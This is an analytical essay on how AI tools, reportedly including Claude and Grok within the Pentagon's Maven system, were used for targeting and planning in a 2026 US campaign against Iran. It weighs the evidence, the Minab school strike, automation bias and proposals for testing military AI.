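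There is strong evidence that Anthropic's language model Claude was part of Maven, although much of it comes from unnamed sources. *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (The News International, 2026) summarises a Washington Post report that Claude was embedded in Maven, which was based partly on three people familiar with the system. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) and The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* also draw on the Post, so they add little independent confirmation. CSIS, which has seen unpublished Palantir documents, separately says that Anthropic's models had powered Maven's language functions up to then.

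Claude's role is less certain. According to The Decoder, the Post said that the system suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance, but this describes Maven as a whole. Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Central Command used Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios". Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) argues instead that Claude did not directly recommend targets. It describes Claude as an add-on that helped people use Maven's other parts, many of which are older than any language model.

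Officials have said little on the record. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, mentioned only "a variety of advanced AI tools". The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, named a different model, Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI. C4ISRNET's *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury* (2026) reports that he told a court Grok had helped to send over 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets in the first four days. He didn't explain how. The government filed his statement to help defeat a lawsuit against a power plant that supplies xAI's data centres, so it had a reason to stress Grok's importance. Both models may have been in use, but the public record doesn't show what each was used for.

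Ranking targets is also a different job from writing an operation plan. Defense One lists the steps between them. The commander asks for options, and intelligence staff build a database of possible targets and a list of places not to strike. Specialists match weapons to targets, and a lawyer advises on the consequences. The Strategy and Plans Directorate then turns the database into a war plan, and the operations staff use the plan to write orders for individual units. The public accounts of AI in Epic Fury are mostly about finding and ranking targets, matching weapons to them and assessing damage, and none describes a model writing the war plan.

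The phrase "course of action" blurs this distinction. Stanley said in March that Maven users could go from identifying a target to a course of action to a strike in one system. Klare (2026) explains in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that these courses of action covered matters such as the direction of attack and the munitions. At the bridge, the equivalent would be choosing which guns should shell the enemy's firing point, whereas the brigade's staff is choosing between the road and the river.

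Maven can do broader planning work. A Pentagon spokesperson quoted in Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* said it can draft potential courses of action, but the Pentagon declined to give specific examples from Iran. According to CSIS, Palantir also lists "AI-enabled deliberate planning" among Maven's features, but that doesn't show whether Central Command used it.

### Why the campaign can't grade the software

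People disagree about how the war has gone. Schmitt (2026), in *The Iran War*, judged in November that the United States had won nearly every military engagement but was losing the war. The Washington Institute's *Iran Didn’t Win the War* argues that Tehran is losing in the long run.

They can't settle this by checking the result against the plan's aims, because the aims are unclear. *The Pentagon classified the mission statement for Operation Epic Fury* (Nieberg and Slayton, 2026) reports that the full mission statement is secret and that officials described the objective differently. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth stressed keeping Iran from getting nuclear weapons, while General Dan Caine, the country's top military officer, spoke of destroying Iran's ability to sustain combat. *Has Trump achieved his goals in the war with Iran?* (Sullivan, 2026) reports an estimate by US sources, about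 a month into the war, that a third of Iran's missile and drone arsenal was destroyed and another third probably damaged, destroyed or buried. That is a good result if the aim was to weaken Iran's forces, but it is much less useful for judging whether the war kept Iran from getting nuclear weapons.

Even an undisputed victory wouldn't show how much the AI contributed, because Israel was also attacking Iran, people reviewed the targets, and there is no matching campaign without Maven to compare. The pace of the strikes is better evidence. Kane and Chaudhry put it at more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, though weapons and sensors have also improved since then. CSIS cites an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000. If the comparison is fair, Maven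 saves a lot of labour, but that doesn't show that striking those targets served the war's aims.

Fast targeting may expose weaknesses in the wider plan. Stanley said in September that the war had shown a need to plan operations against a 90-day picture of the munitions stock (Defense One, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, 2026). A campaign can use up its missiles too quickly even if every target on its list is real and correctly ranked.

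The campaign's worst known error is as hard to attribute as its successes. On the first day, an American missile hit a girls' school in the town of Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. The building had once belonged to a neighbouring military base, and US intelligence records didn't show that it had become a school. Defense One argues that Maven let staffs produce targets faster than people could verify them. Officials told the New York Times that human error was a more likely cause than new technology. RUSI also blames people, but thinks AI tools almost certainly played some part in the strike. Klare writes that the school was on an AI-generated list, but also that it is unclear whether AI played a role. A staff using paper files could have made the same mistake, though they might have had more time to catch it.

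Investigators could grade the target list separately from the war, because whether a building was a school has a true answer. They could draw 500 of the 13,000 targets at random and establish what stood at each place on the day. If the list was right about all 500, they could be 95 percent confident that its error rate was below about 0.6 percent, which would still allow up to about 78 wrong targets. To assess the AI, they would also need logs of which entries the software suggested, which ones people rejected, and how long the checks took.

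### Adopt first or test first?

Stanley wants to move quickly. He argues that AI will enter everything anyway, and that "the way we've always done it is the most risky course of action." He has a point about delay, since an army that waits for better tests keeps using a slow and error-prone process in the meantime. But he can't show that the old way is the riskiest without knowing how often the new way fails.

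Richards and Arrington want to redesign the headquarters by shrinking the part of the staff that produces information and mostly keeping the part that coordinates it and is accountable for it. A smaller headquarters is easier to disperse and gives off fewer signals for an enemy to find. They acknowledge that it also has fewer people to take over if the network fails or a section chief is lost. They propose trying this in one headquarters first.

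Chapa and Cantu also recommend restructuring planning teams, with set points at which officers must compare their work with the model's. In the Marine trial, students used the tool less after mission analysis and often asked one another instead. Those who kept using it reported better answers, but as Chapa and Cantu suggest, they may simply have been the keenest students. The college judged success by whether students wrestled with the tool, not by whether they wrote flawless plans. That is reasonable for a school, but it means the trial provides evidence about how to get officers to use AI, not about whether AI improves their plans.

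CSIS wants better measurement to accompany adoption. It found that only about 2 percent of studies that benchmark AI concern defence, and most of those deal with cyberattacks and biological threats. It proposes a shared set of military tests that would treat a model like a junior staff officer and judge how well it interprets the commander's intent. Kane and Chaudhry similarly complain that the Pentagon has increased the number of AI suppliers cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight without a matching increase in its ability to evaluate them.

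Such tests would catch gross failures before a war. CSIS also wants them to show whether a tool gives commanders a real advantage, but for whole plans they could only do so through graders and simulators. Developers may also train, deliberately or not, on any test that guides purchases, so the Pentagon would have to keep some of the problems secret and replace them often.

Some planners worry more about how a model's drafts affect their readers than about the model itself. Christopher Denzel, a Marine planner at US Forces Japan, used Claude through Maven to help design a peacetime campaign plan, so his account is better evidence about AI planning than most reports from Iran. In *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It’s Not*, Denzel (2026) warns that the models write balanced, orderly plans that hide the fact that nobody has decided what matters most. He has seen staffs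 treat a coherent recommendation as a decision.

His team made good use of the same weakness. The command has military, diplomatic and policy duties that don't fit together neatly, and the models kept producing tidy schemes that each distorted at least one of them. Because a new scheme took almost no effort, the planners could generate several and see where each one failed. They then advised the commander to accept three separate roles instead of forcing them into one hierarchy. Denzel wants staffs to present machine drafts together with the points at which they fail.

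He goes further and argues that no algorithm can set a commander's priorities, because they are not in the data. The argument is convincing about authority, since only the commander may decide how many lives to risk to save an hour. It is weaker as a claim about what models can do, because a model could flag that the guidance doesn't rank two aims and prompt the commander to rank them. The warning about drafts also comes from one officer's experience, and human staffs wrote smooth plans that avoided hard choices long before they had software.

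In *Operational Art In The Digital Age*, Hochfellner (2026) shares the concern about judgement and recommends simulated planning exercises with compulsory pauses for reflection to counter automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. An army could test whether officers need these exercises by planting the same serious omission in a polished machine draft and a rougher human one, giving each draft to 50 officers, and counting how many notice. Adding a polished human draft and a rough machine one would show whether the polish or the machine's authorship makes officers more likely to miss the omission.

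The pilot that Richards and Arrington propose could serve both camps if a conventional headquarters worked on the same problems and independent officers graded both sets of plans without knowing which headquarters wrote them. With only one headquarters of each kind, a difference in grades could reflect the talents of the staffs rather than the new design, so the army would have to rotate staffs between them. It should also keep its existing planning posts until the results are in, because planners take years to train and an army that cut them could not quickly replace them if it then found a serious flaw in the software.
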